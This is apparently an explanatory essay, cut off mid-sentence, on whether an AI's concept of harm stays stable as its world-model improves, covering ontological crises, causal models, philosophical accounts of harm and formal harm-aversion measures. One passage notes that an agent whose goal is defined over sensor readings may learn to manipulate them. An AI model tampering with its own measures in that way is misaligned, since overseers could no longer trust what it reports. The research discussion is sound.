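# Whether the concept of harm stays stable as an AI's model of the world improves

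## What is harm, and what would it take for the concept to stay stable?

To harm someone, in the ordinary sense, is to make things go badly for them, for example by injuring, ruining, frightening or killing them. Law and ethics have long had rules against harm, and AI companies now train their systems to avoid it. The concept developed among people who could see the nearest effects of their actions and guess at a few more. An AI system may eventually trace causes, probabilities and remote consequences that no person could. "Harm" might then keep its meaning and apply to more cases. Or whether an act was harmful might turn out to depend on the *baseline* (the alternative state or action with which one compares what happened), with no fact to settle which baseline to use.

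*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) shows where such a system gets its concept of harm. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a language model, a neural network that produces text. The crowdworkers tried to draw harmful replies out of it and picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn. The core dataset held 42,000 of these comparisons. The researchers largely let the crowdworkers rely on their own intuitions about what harm is, and later found that the two groups agreed, on average, only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, sorted the crowdworkers' prompts by topic and found that most of the crowdworkers had taken harm to mean something racist, violent or illegal. A few prompts had no visible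 connection with harm, such as one asking whether time only flows forward.

Suppose a later system, trained on judgments like these, runs a large city's traffic lights and predicts the effects of its settings far better than the crowdworkers or anyone else could. It predicts that thirty more seconds of red on one avenue will worsen the air for a child with asthma on a side street, delay one ambulance, and speed up another. The change will also affect who misses which train, who meets whom, and eventually which children are born. Every setting leaves somebody worse off than some other setting would have. The crowdworkers would have called running the lights harmless, because it doesn't involve robbing or insulting anyone.

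Keeping the system ignorant would not solve the problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026) separates an agent's goal from its world-model, its account of how the world works and how its actions change it. In the paper's example, a pizza drone has a friendly goal but a mislabelled map, so its deliveries may still go badly wrong. More competent agents also tend to have better world-models. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that one can recover a model of the environment from the policy of an agent that achieves long sequences of goals, and that the recovered model gets more accurate as the agent fails less often or manages longer sequences. For agents that handle only one-step goals, the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

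### A goal written in the terms of an old model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes how an agent's goal can stop applying when its model of the world changes. The paper represents the goal as a utility function, which assigns each possible state of the world a number for how good it is. These states are defined by the agent's model, which de Blanc calls its ontology. If the agent replaces the model, the function doesn't assign numbers to the new states. In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows classical physics has to keep a region at a set temperature, a goal its programmers defined in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that corresponds to "atom". The agent is then in an *ontological crisis* and cannot plan for its goal until it has worked out what the goal means in the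 new model.

Defining the agent's goal over its sensor readings would avoid the crisis, since the readings stay the same kind of thing when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. People who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and a reading is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

His own solution is to translate states of the new model, $O_1$, into states of the old one, $O_0$, so that the agent can still use its utility function $U$. He looks for a map $\phi$ from each state of $O_1$ to a probability distribution over states of $O_0$. The agent scores a new state by translating it with $\phi$ and then applying $U$. To find $\phi$, he also needs a map in the other direction, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse. He requires that each model be able to simulate the other. If the agent translates a state of $O_1$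 into $O_0$, uses $O_0$ to predict the result of an action, and translates that prediction back into $O_1$, the result should be close to what $O_1$ predicts directly. The same should hold when starting from $O_0$, and a state and its translation should also give similar predictions of what the agent will sense.

In symbols, let $T^x$ be a model's table of transition probabilities under action $x$, let $A$ be its table of sensor probabilities, and let $D$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The best pair of maps makes this sum as small as possible:

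$$\sum_x \left[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) \right] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

De Blanc tried this on a toy case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten computer runs matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, so the translated goal is still to stand at the right end, as one would expect. The middle cell of the new corridor matched the old second and third cells about equally.

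That caused no problem, because neither of those cells carried any value. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell, the same map would have given the new middle cell a score of about 0.5, even though nothing about the corridor makes that cell half of a second cell. The procedure returns a number for every borderline case, so the number is not evidence that the case had an answer. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states, and the computation becomes intractable for large ones.

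The concept of harm looks most vulnerable in borderline cases. *Ontology identification*, an essay on the same problem, imagines an agent built to make diamonds. Its programmers knew nothing of atomic nuclei and defined diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Once the agent discovers nuclei, it encounters carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Even if the agent knows all the chemistry, it still has to decide whether a carbon-14 crystal counts as diamond. The essay compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, since we may know the facts about the chimpanzee's brain and still be unsure how much to care. It also warns that such problems will arise long before any revolution in physics, because even finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds would raise them.

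Other cases are easier. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that when something you value turns out to consist of something else, you should by default value that in the same way. A person who cares about warmth and learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles has lost nothing, because warm water is still warm. The default helps less if "warmth" had covered both fireplaces and chili peppers, because then the word names two things and somebody has to choose which one to keep valuing. Much of the dispute about harm is over which of these two cases harm resembles.

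Unlike de Blanc's agent, a trained network has no written definition of harm that could visibly break. It has a pattern of internal activity. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) learns, for each layer of a network, a direction in that activity that marks harmfulness, and measures how closely the activity on a given prompt aligns with it, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the open model Llama-3.1-8B, harmful prompts scored near zero for about the first eight layers, climbed steadily through the middle ones and ended at roughly 0.4 or above. Benign prompts stayed around zero. The pattern recurred in all four model families tested. These scores measure harmfulness in requests, which is narrower than harm in the world, but they illustrate the difficulty. A direction gives a score for any input. If further training shifts the network's other representations, the score will not become undefined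 as de Blanc's utility function does, and nothing will indicate whether it is still correct.

Written instructions do not supply the missing definition either. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) recalls Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbidding robots to harm humans, a rule that is nearly impossible to implement in traditional programming because "harm" is so ill-defined. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, is written in ordinary language. It lists considerations that affect how much weight a potential harm should get, including its probability and severity, whether the person consented, the counterfactual impact of Claude's action, and whether Claude is the proximate cause. Ethical terms it does not specify are meant to have their normal meaning in context. Counterfactual impact and proximate cause are causal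 notions, and making them precise requires a model of what depends on what.

### Working out what would have happened

A *structural causal model* consists of a set of variables and a set of equations for how each depends on others. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, use a forest fire. Let $L$ be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not, let $M$ be 1 if an arsonist lights a match, and let $F$ be 1 if the forest burns. Dry wood and sufficient oxygen stay in the background as things the model takes for granted. Given those, either event is enough for a fire:

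$$F = \max(L, M)$$

Suppose the sky was clear and the arsonist lit the match, so $L = 0$, $M = 1$ and therefore $F = 1$. To find out what would have happened without the match, we *intervene* on $M$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes an intervention as overriding whatever normally determines a variable and setting its value directly, while leaving every other equation unchanged. Setting $M$ to 0 gives $F = \max(0, 0) = 0$, so there would have been no fire. The change carries forward to a variable's effects but not back to its causes. If we instead set $F$ to 0, as a sudden downpour might, $M$ stays at 1, because putting out the fire doesn't change the fact that the match was lit.

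This calculation is the *but-for test*, which calls an event a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The match passes this test. If the fire also destroyed a cabin, and its owner would have been better off with the cabin standing, the same reasoning suggests that the arsonist harmed the owner, at least on accounts of harm that compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Some accounts define harm differently.

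The test has a well-known defect. Suppose lightning strikes the same forest at the same moment, so that $L$ and $M$ are both 1. The forest still burns if either one alone is set to 0, so neither event passes the test and the fire appears to have had no cause. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. The test also fails in cases of *preemption*, where a second event would have brought about the outcome if the first had not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001, revised 2024), more than forty years of discussion have cast doubt on any simple analysis of this kind.

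### Four ways for a model to improve

A *refinement* is any change that makes a model more detailed, more accurate or further-reaching. The most familiar kind adds variables. For example, adding oxygen to the forest model makes oxygen a cause of the fire, since nothing burns without it. Halpern and Pearl accept this and call it a feature of their approach. They think people who disagree about a cause should argue about which model represents the world better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether something is a "direct cause" also depends on the choice of variables, because a new variable may come between two old ones. In the traffic-light example, the new variables would be the queue of cars, the exhaust and the state of the child's lungs.

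Better physics and better probabilities can instead make a rule probabilistic. Dropped matches often go out, so $F = \max(L, M)$ might give way to a rule that a match in damp grass starts a fire three times in ten. Modellers can put the randomness into background variables, such as the exact dampness of the grass, so that fixing those variables gives a single answer about what would have happened. If the world is fundamentally random, there may be no further variables to fix, and "would the cabin have burned anyway?" may have only a probability for an answer.

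A better model can also follow an act's consequences further into the future. The fire that destroyed the cabin might also have cleared undergrowth that would have fueled a worse fire fifteen years later. Families who moved away might have had children who would not otherwise have existed. These later effects don't change who lit the match, but they can change whether the consequences of lighting it were good or bad overall.

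An agent can revise its moral views about whose life counts, or what counts as a life going badly, without changing its model of the physical world. If it comes to think deer matter, it will recognize that a forest fire harms them, which it had previously overlooked. Anthropic leaves room for such revisions, since its constitution treats ethics as an open field of inquiry, more like unresolved questions in physics or mathematics than a settled code.

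### Three tests of stability

A concept is *stable* if it passes three tests as the model improves. The first is that verdicts on clear cases must not change. If an agent learned enough cell biology to decide that stabbing a passer-by harms nobody, because it only moves cells around, the sensible conclusion would be that the agent had lost the concept. Arbital applies the same standard to heat: anyone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter should still prefer it after learning what heat is. The test covers only clear cases, because people who agree 63 per cent of the time do not provide a settled verdict on every case.

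For the concept to stay stable, any change in a verdict must come from a newly learned fact. If the traffic system discovers that queueing cars bring on the child's asthma attacks, it should stop classing the long red light as harmless, and its operators can point to what it learned. But a system might also reverse that verdict because it has started measuring the long red light against a city with no traffic instead of against last year's timings. That reversal fails the requirement because it comes from a change of baseline and not from any new fact about the city.

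The concept must also keep guiding choices. If harming someone means leaving them worse off than they would have been under some available alternative, every timing plan for the lights harms somebody, and an instruction to avoid harm rules out all of them, including the current one. If the concept required so much proof that no remote effect ever counted as harm, it would be of equally little use to a system whose effects are mostly remote.

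Passing one test does not guarantee passing another. Suppose the arsonist's prosecutors learn that lightning struck at the same instant as the match. Under the but-for test, the match is no longer a cause, because the forest would have burned anyway. That change traces to a fact, but the result is still wrong, because a man who sets fire to a dry forest, which then burns, is a clear case of causing harm. The fault lies with the but-for test, and a better account of causation might still count the match as a cause.

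So a changed verdict is not in itself a failure. An agent whose verdicts never changed would keep calling the red light harmless while the child wheezed, and the better model was meant to catch such things. De Blanc's agent now heads for the fifth cell instead of the fourth because it learned that the corridor was longer than it had thought, but its goal is the same.

An agent that learns that deer feel pain has learned an ordinary fact. Moral revision is harder to classify, because if the agent already knew about the pain and only now concludes that it matters, whether it has learned anything depends on whether there are moral facts. Anthropic deliberately leaves that question open. One workable check is to give two parties all the same non-moral facts and see whether they still disagree. If they do, more facts of that kind will not resolve the disagreement. Two diamond-makers might disagree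 in this way about whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as a diamond.

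## What are the main accounts of harm, and which cases break them?

Almost everyone will agree that the arsonist who burned down the cabin harmed its owner, but philosophers disagree about what makes this true. All four main accounts can count this case as harm, so to choose between them, philosophers invent cases in which the accounts imply different answers.

### Four accounts

The *counterfactual comparative account* holds that an event harms someone if and only if they would have been better off without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, spells this out with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. You take the world most like ours in which the event doesn't happen, and see how well the person fares there. Pitcovski (2022), in *Explaining Harm*, also gives a measure of how harmful the event was. Let $W_S$ be how well a world goes for a person $S$, let $@$ be the actual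 world, and let $w_{\neg e}$ be the nearest world without the event $e$. Then the harm is

$$H(e) = W_S(w_{\neg e}) - W_S(@)$$

If $H$ is negative, the event was a benefit. The best argument for this account is that it explains why death harms. Someone who dies instantly at twenty does not suffer afterward, so it is hard to find a bad state that the death puts them in. The death is terrible because they lose the decades they would otherwise have had, which the formula includes.

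The *causal account* holds that an event harms someone if and only if it causes them to be in a bad or worse state. In a case from Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, an all-knowing being forms the belief that Robin is in pain as soon as he is. If the being had not formed that belief, Robin would not have been in pain, so the comparative account implies that the belief harms him, even though it has no effect on him. The causal account avoids this mistake. But its plainest version, on which a "bad state" has to be bad in itself, as pain is, implies that killing someone painlessly is harmless.

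Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, keeps the causal requirement and restores the comparative one. On his *contrastive* account, someone suffers harm when an event $c$, rather than an alternative $c^*$, causes an outcome $e$, rather than $e^*$, and $e$ leaves them worse off than $e^*$ would have. Drinking hemlock rather than wine harmed Socrates, but sipping the hemlock rather than guzzling it did not. Context supplies the contrasts, so the same event can harm someone relative to one contrast and not another. Northcott accepts this, and holds that the answer is objective once the contrasts are fixed. T. D. Bontly's contrastive account is similar. As *Bontly on harm and the nonidentity problem* explains, its contrasts are the actions we are willing to take seriously as alternatives.

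The *historical account* compares people with their own past. *What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou, 2024) defends a version in which an event harms someone if and only if it causes them to be worse off than before. This fits the ordinary thought that harm involves a change, and the baseline is a state that really existed. The account runs into problems when someone was about to get better. In one of Johansson and Risberg's cases, Bamm-Bamm is recovering from a long illness when his mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. He ends up no worse off than he was before the drug, but she has clearly harmed him.

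On the *non-comparative account*, associated with Seana Shiffrin, to be harmed is to be in a bad state, whatever the alternatives were. *Harm and Its Moral Significance* (Shiffrin 2012) starts from the idea that preventing and relieving harm seems to matter more morally than providing benefits of the same size or even larger ones. That is hard to explain if harm and benefit are only moves down and up a single scale. The account has trouble with an example that Northcott borrows from the philosopher Matthew Hanser, in which two people have equally dim sight. One lost clear vision in an accident, and the other was blind until a surgeon partly restored her sight. Most people would say that only the first has been harmed, although both are in the same state.

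Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* combines the historical and non-comparative accounts, so a harm can be either a loss of well-being or the presence of ill-being. Unruh also distinguishes suffering a harm from being harmed by something. If a pill temporarily raises a man's well-being, he suffers a harm when the effect wears off, but Unruh denies that the pill harmed him, because it did not cause the drop.

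### Batman's heart attack

The philosopher Ben Bradley describes a case of preemption in which Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. In the nearest world without the heart attack, the cannonball kills Batman moments later. He loses almost nothing by dying first, so $H$ is about zero, and the comparative account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. The account also implies that the cannonball did not harm him, since he would still have died of the heart attack without it.

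The causal account seems to do better here, as Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2022) acknowledge in *Causal Accounts of Harming*, because the heart attack killed Batman and the cannonball didn't. But that verdict requires an account of causation that can handle preemption, and the but-for test can't. Northcott complains that theorists who leave causation undefined have only hidden the problem.

Hanna defends the comparative account by distinguishing *overall* harm from *pro tanto* harm, which is harm in some respect. Life-saving surgery harms a patient in one respect, because it is invasive, but benefits her overall. He argues that the heart attack likewise harmed Batman in some respects but not overall, since the cannonball was about to kill him anyway. If the heart attack hurt less than the cannonball would have, it may even have benefited him. Bradley concedes that if Batman had known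 he would die either way, he probably would not have cared which one killed him.

Northcott doubts that verdicts about preemption are reliable. In one of Hanser's cases, a hotel guest returns an unused drinks coupon, and the receptionist gives it to a newcomer, who becomes ill from the drink. The receptionist had plenty of other coupons to hand out. Most people deny that returning the coupon harmed the newcomer. In another of Hanser's cases, a loan shark breaks a shopkeeper's legs just before hired thugs arrive to do the same, and people agree that the loan shark harmed him. Northcott argues that the two cases have the same structure and that the verdicts differ because of framing. He may be right about the coupon, but that gives little reason to doubt that the loan shark harmed the shopkeeper by breaking his legs.

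### Comparing with doing nothing

A case by Alastair Norcross causes Hanna more trouble. Bobby Knight, enraged by a philosopher called Phil, chokes him. If Knight had not applied what he learned in anger management classes, he would have dismembered Phil. On the comparative account, the choking benefits Phil overall. Bradley objects that someone could then make their violence beneficial by becoming the sort of maniac who would otherwise do something worse.

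Hanna's answer depends on how much control Knight has. If choking Phil is the only way Knight can stop himself from dismembering him, Hanna thinks the choking benefits Phil. If Knight acts freely, Hanna instead compares the choking with the nearest world in which Knight does not freely perform an act of that *type*. Knight's intentions determine the type, but he intends both to hurt Phil and to restrain himself. If the intention to restrain himself determined the type, the choking would again count as beneficial. Hanna therefore uses the more fundamental intention, to hurt Phil, which explains why Knight would attack him either way. The right comparison is then a world in which Knight doesn't try to hurt Phil at all.

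Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* gives a counterexample to Hanna's revised account. Suppose Knight also has the delusion that beating people with a baseball bat improves their character. If he had not been trying to hurt Phil, he would have tried to help him by beating him with the bat, which would have been worse than the choking. Hanna's revised account therefore implies that the choking was harmless.

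Immerman proposes that you harm someone if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing. On this account, Knight harms Phil whether or not he would otherwise have used the bat. The account also avoids counting some benefits as harms. Suppose you cheer up a sad friend with kind words, but would otherwise have taken her out for a meal that would have cheered her up more. The original comparative account counts your kind words as a harm, while Immerman's counts them as a benefit because they leave her better off than if you had done nothing.

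Johansson and Risberg (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, reply with cases in which someone does two things at once. In one, Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song. If the kick lowers Brian's well-being by ten points and the song raises it by four, he ends up at −6, whereas he would be at zero if Alexander had done nothing. Because Brian is worse off than he would then have been, Immerman's account implies that the singing harms him. If the kick were softer and the song lovely enough to outweigh it, the account would imply that the kick is harmless.

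One might try to consider each act separately, by asking whether Brian would have been worse off if Alexander had *only* sung than if he had done nothing. That gives the right answer for Brian. But suppose someone injects a woman with two chemicals at once, which cause enormous pleasure together but enormous pain separately. Injecting either one alone would have been worse for her than doing nothing, so the revised test counts both injections as harmful, although together they made her very happy. The original comparative account gets the kick, the song and the injections right, so Immerman's account fixes Knight but creates problems in cases that had none before.

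### Two shots and one death

Suppose two bullets hit a man at the same instant and kill him painlessly, and either alone would have done so. If either bullet had missed, the other would still have killed him, so the comparative account implies that neither shot harmed him. This is overdetermination, the same problem the but-for test had with lightning and a match in a dry forest.

Neil Feit's answer is *plural harm*, the view that the shots harm the man together. You look for the smallest group of events such that the person would have been better off if none of them had happened. (Feit's full formula, which Pitcovski sets out, also covers cases with several such groups.) Removing only one bullet wouldn't save the man, but removing both would, so the two shots together harmed him. Hanna applies the same idea to Batman. The heart attack and the events involving the cannonball together deprive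 Batman of his future, and Hanna counts the heart attack as pro tanto harmful because it belongs to that group.

Grouping is convincing for the two bullets but less so for Batman, because the cannonball belongs to the harmful group as much as the heart attack does, although it arrived too late to hurt him. Grouping does not help with Knight either, because the dismemberment never happened and so there is no second attack to group with the choking. Hanna reports that Feit's account still implies the choking was beneficial.

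### Golf clubs that Robin never got

The comparative account also seems to count some cases of merely failing to help as harm. In another of Bradley's cases, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, but Bradley thinks it implausible that Batman has harmed him.

Hanna replies that the account applies to events, and not giving someone a present isn't obviously an event. Even a decision not to give Robin the Batmobile may be harmless, because the nearest world without that decision may be one in which the idea never occurred to Batman. But if Batman really would have handed over the golf clubs, Hanna accepts that Batman's change of mind harmed Robin slightly. He argues that the Joker harmed Robin, and did so only by changing Batman's mind, so Batman's change of mind must have harmed Robin too. Hanna suspects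 that people resist this conclusion because the Joker's motives are worse than Batman's. Anyone who doubts that missing a present is a harm can deny that the Joker harmed Robin, and Hanna offers them a version of the account with a minimum size for harms.

Justin Klocksiem, who also defends the comparative account, proposes distinguishing between there being harm and an agent having done harm. In *Doing Harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise three sets of problems for that proposal.

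Northcott's example is harder to explain away. You promise to water his plants while he is out of town, you forget, and they die. The plants would have lived if you had watered them, but the same is true of the Queen of England, and only you seem to have harmed him. Northcott's contrastive account gives the expected verdict because the salient alternative is the one in which you water the plants. But that alternative is salient because of a norm about whose job it was. Someone who knew everything about the causes of the plants' death, but nothing about promises or friendship, could not distinguish your failure to water them from the Queen's.

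### Explanations and questions

Pitcovski thinks that the comparative account also misjudges how much harm an event does. In one example, an army threatens to torture everyone in a town for life unless the townspeople execute one person by midnight. They pick Joseph by lottery and give him a poison that causes terrible pain and then kills him. The account measures the harm of his death by comparing what happened with the nearest world without it. Pitcovski argues that in that world the lottery picked someone else. Joseph would then have escaped the pain too, so the comparison counts the pain as part of the harm of the death that followed it. If we instead imagine that he survives the poison, the army tortures the whole town, including Joseph, and the comparison makes his death look good for him.

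His alternative is that an event is harmful to the extent that the states it explains are, overall, bad for the person. Joseph's death explains why he has no happy old age, but it doesn't explain pain that came before it. This account also covers cases that a causal account misses. If your mother wants you not to join a cult, your joining explains the frustration of her wish but doesn't cause it, because your joining is the frustration of her wish.

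Critics have answered with a dilemma about when an event explains why something did not happen. If the event can explain this only when the thing would otherwise have happened, then Knight's choking Phil cannot explain why Phil had no peaceful afternoon, since he was not going to have one anyway, and the old problem returns. If there is no such requirement, a different case causes trouble. Serena gives Rupert a drug that causes a headache of 100 units of pain and numbs the rest of his body, so that he cannot feel more pain than that. She would otherwise have given him nothing. The drug explains why he is not feeling 200 units of pain, so Pitcovski's account, at least as these critics refine it, implies that the drug spared him an agony he was never going to feel.

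Thieme, in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, thinks the comparative account goes wrong by treating every description of an act alike. In one example, Jill punches Jack, a film star, and ruins his career. She could have left him alone, but if she had not punched him she would have shot him. Thieme divides the outcomes open to Jill into two groups: those in which Jack's life is close enough to the best available to be worth wanting, and the rest. Leaving him alone leads to the first group, and punching or shooting him leads to the second. The relevant comparison is therefore between attacking him and not attacking him, and attacking him left him worse off. Punching is a way of attacking, so the punch harmed him. The same reasoning applies to a gangster who shoots and blows up his victim at the same time.

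Thieme admits that "close enough" is vague, and his account so far applies only to the acts of a single agent, so it leaves out Batman's heart attack and the two independent gunmen. The account also seems to make harm depend heavily on which options are available, because a life counts as close enough if it is more like the best one available than like the worst. Suppose Batman gives Robin good golf clubs when his only alternative is to give him nothing. The gift is a benefit. But if Batman could also have given Robin half of Wayne Enterprises, the gift appears to become a harm, since life with golf clubs is probably more like life without them than like life with a vast fortune. An agent that discovered a much better option than those it knew about might therefore have to reclassify many ordinary kindnesses as harms. The concept would then fail the first test of stability, that verdicts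 on clear cases must not change.

Johansson and Risberg suggest giving up on the repairs. They propose that to harm someone is to affect their well-being adversely, and they do not analyse "adversely affect" any further. People can apply this account well enough by intuition, and it fits nearly all the cases above, but it gives a machine nothing to calculate.

### Which disputes a better causal model could settle

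Several of these arguments depend on ordinary facts. Whether Batman would have handed over the clubs depends on how firmly he intended to. For Hanna, whether the choking was good luck for Phil depends on how much control Knight had. In real cases of preemption, investigators often don't know whether the second threat would have succeeded. If an AI with a better model learned that the cannonball was going to miss, the comparative account's verdict on the heart attack would change from no harm to grave harm. The concept of harm could still be stable, because a newly learned fact explains the change.

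Other disputes would remain, because philosophers stipulate the facts when they invent the case. Everyone who argues about Batman already knows that the cannonball was on target, but they still disagree about which alternative to compare his death with, and more causal detail won't settle that. The same is true of Knight. When the leading accounts judge an act, they hold fixed what else the agent would freely choose to do. Thieme (2025) argues in *Actualism and Joint Harm* that they should not. Even if we could predict perfectly what Knight would have done next, we would still have to decide whether to count it in his favour.

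Time raises a similar problem. Hanser's example is the hero of *The Six Million Dollar Man*, who shatters his legs and receives bionic ones that are better than the originals. Northcott replies that the accident was harmful if we are interested in his well-being immediately afterwards, and beneficial if we are interested in his well-being in the long run. De Villiers-Botha (2018) argues in *Harm* that the comparative account only appears to be neutral about what well-being is.

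The two bullets fall somewhere in between. A better account of causation might establish that each bullet was a cause of the man's death, but that would leave open whether each shot did the whole harm or the two did it only together. Thieme (2026), in *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination*, argues that such cases show the importance of *grounding*, the relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another, as when joining the cult is what frustrates your mother's wish. Adding more causes to an ordinary causal model would not supply that relation.

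The comparison may also lack a definite answer even when everyone agrees on what to compare. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that chancy physics would create a problem for the comparative account. Adam Wingårdh, in a paper whose abstract appears in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), goes further and argues that in most *standard* cases of harm it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that they would not have been. If he is right, the comparative account faces this problem even in the case of the arsonist and the cabin.

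## How can harm be defined formally for a machine?

To weigh harm against other things, a machine needs a quantity it can calculate. Two papers propose definitions of harm that work inside structural causal models. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns the counterfactual comparative account into a formula. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) bases its definition on actual causation, which concerns which event caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion. The two definitions assign different amounts of harm to the same medicine.

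### Falling short of a default action

The formula of Richens and colleagues needs a causal model, a utility function $U$ for the person affected, and a default action $\bar a$, which serves as the baseline. Suppose the agent took action $a$ in circumstances $x$, and outcome $y$ followed. The harm is

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

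Here $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that the default action would have produced. To calculate the harm $h$, you take each outcome $y^*$ that would have been better for the person than what they got, and weight the difference in utility by the probability that the default would have led to $y^*$, given everything that happened. You then add these up, counting outcomes that would have been worse as zero. The benefit $b$ is the same sum with the two utilities swapped. Before acting, an agent averages $h$ over the outcomes it expects.

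The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent recover. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. The recovery rates are identical, but according to the paper, doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

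Let recovery be worth 1 and death 0, and let the default be no treatment. Nobody who dies after treatment 1 would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0. For treatment 2, the paper assumes that the allergy is independent of the robustness that lets half the patients recover unaided. That gives four groups:

| Patients | Share | Untreated | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, not allergic | 40% | recover | recover |
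| Robust, allergic | 10% | recover | die |
| Not robust, not allergic | 40% | die | recover |
| Not robust, allergic | 10% | die | die |

Only the robust patients with the allergy are worse off for the treatment, so its expected harm is 0.1. Its expected benefit is 0.4. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm. In both cases benefit minus harm is 0.3, which is the gain in recovery over leaving everyone untreated. Richens and colleagues prove that this always holds:

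$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \bar a] = \mathbb{E}[b \mid a] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid a]$$

An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in exchange for an equal amount of extra benefit.

### Giving harm extra weight

To make an agent prefer treatment 1, Richens and colleagues replace its utility function with a *harm-penalised utility*:

$$V = U - \lambda h$$

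The number $\lambda$ is the agent's *harm aversion*. The agent accepts one more unit of harm only in exchange for at least $1 + \lambda$ more units of benefit, which is two units when $\lambda = 1$.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution about risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to twenty, make a trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. A risk-averse assistant, which penalises variance, does not choose the extra $10 at any level of risk aversion. Above a certain level it cancels the investment, because its objective does not distinguish losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway. A harm-averse assistant takes the $10 if $\lambda$ is above about 12. Below that it multiplies the investment by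 twenty, so Alice's safety depends heavily on the value chosen for $\lambda$.

The paper also applies the method to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials. Harm here means a patient's symptoms improve less than they would have on a zero dose. Near the dose with the greatest average effect, small gains in effect come with large increases in harm. A somewhat lower dose reduces the effect by 2 per cent and the harm by 90 per cent. With $\lambda$ at 100, the best dose falls from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day.

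Penalising bad outcomes directly, without asking what would have happened otherwise, may not stop an agent from causing needless harm. A designer could, for example, score a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1, or let human raters supply such scores. Richens and colleagues call any score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome a *factual objective*. They prove that for every factual objective, there is some change in how outcomes arise after which the agent may choose needlessly harmful actions. An action is needlessly harmful if another action would have had at least as much expected utility and less harm. The theorem assumes that the agent has at least two actions besides the default, and that outcomes matter enough that no action is preferable regardless of what happens.

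The proof compares two worlds in which every action has the same success rate. In one, most of the people who die under a certain treatment would have lived without it, while in the other, most would have died anyway. A factual objective scores the treatment identically in both worlds, so it must rank the treatment wrongly in one of them. Retraining the agent after a change from one world to the other does not help, because the outcome data are the same in both. The theorem does not show how often such changes occur in practice. But it applies to much of current training, including rewards learned from human judgments like those Anthropic collected, as long as those rewards depend only on what the agent did and what followed.

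### A test for who would recover anyway

Suppose that researchers learn more about the disease and develop a test that shows which patients would recover untreated. Doctors can now leave the robust half alone, and all of them recover. They give treatment 2 to the other half, of whom 80 per cent recover. The overall recovery rate is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$$

One patient in ten still dies of the allergic reaction, but they would all have died without treatment, so the expected harm is zero. Using the test with treatment 1 gives only $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$, the same as giving treatment 1 to everyone. Treatment 2 is therefore the better choice for a patient the test shows is not robust, although it was the worse choice for a patient whose robustness is unknown.

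The utility function, the default and the definition of harm are unchanged. Before the test, doctors could say only that treatment 2 had an expected harm of 0.1 for any patient. Now they can say that the expected harm is 0.2 for a robust patient and zero for anyone else. Refining the model has made the concept of harm more precise here, and a new fact about the patient explains each changed verdict.

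### Causing an outcome below a default utility

Beckers and colleagues use a more permissive test of causation than the but-for test. To find out whether $X = x$ rather than $X = x'$ caused outcome $o$ rather than $o'$, you change $X$ to $x'$, and you may hold some other variables fixed at their actual values. If $o'$ then results, the answer is yes. A further condition keeps irrelevant details out of the cause. The but-for test is the special case in which you hold nothing fixed.

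Their model also includes a default utility $d$, a level of well-being instead of an action. An event $X = x$ that leads to outcome $o$ *harms* a person if it meets two conditions:

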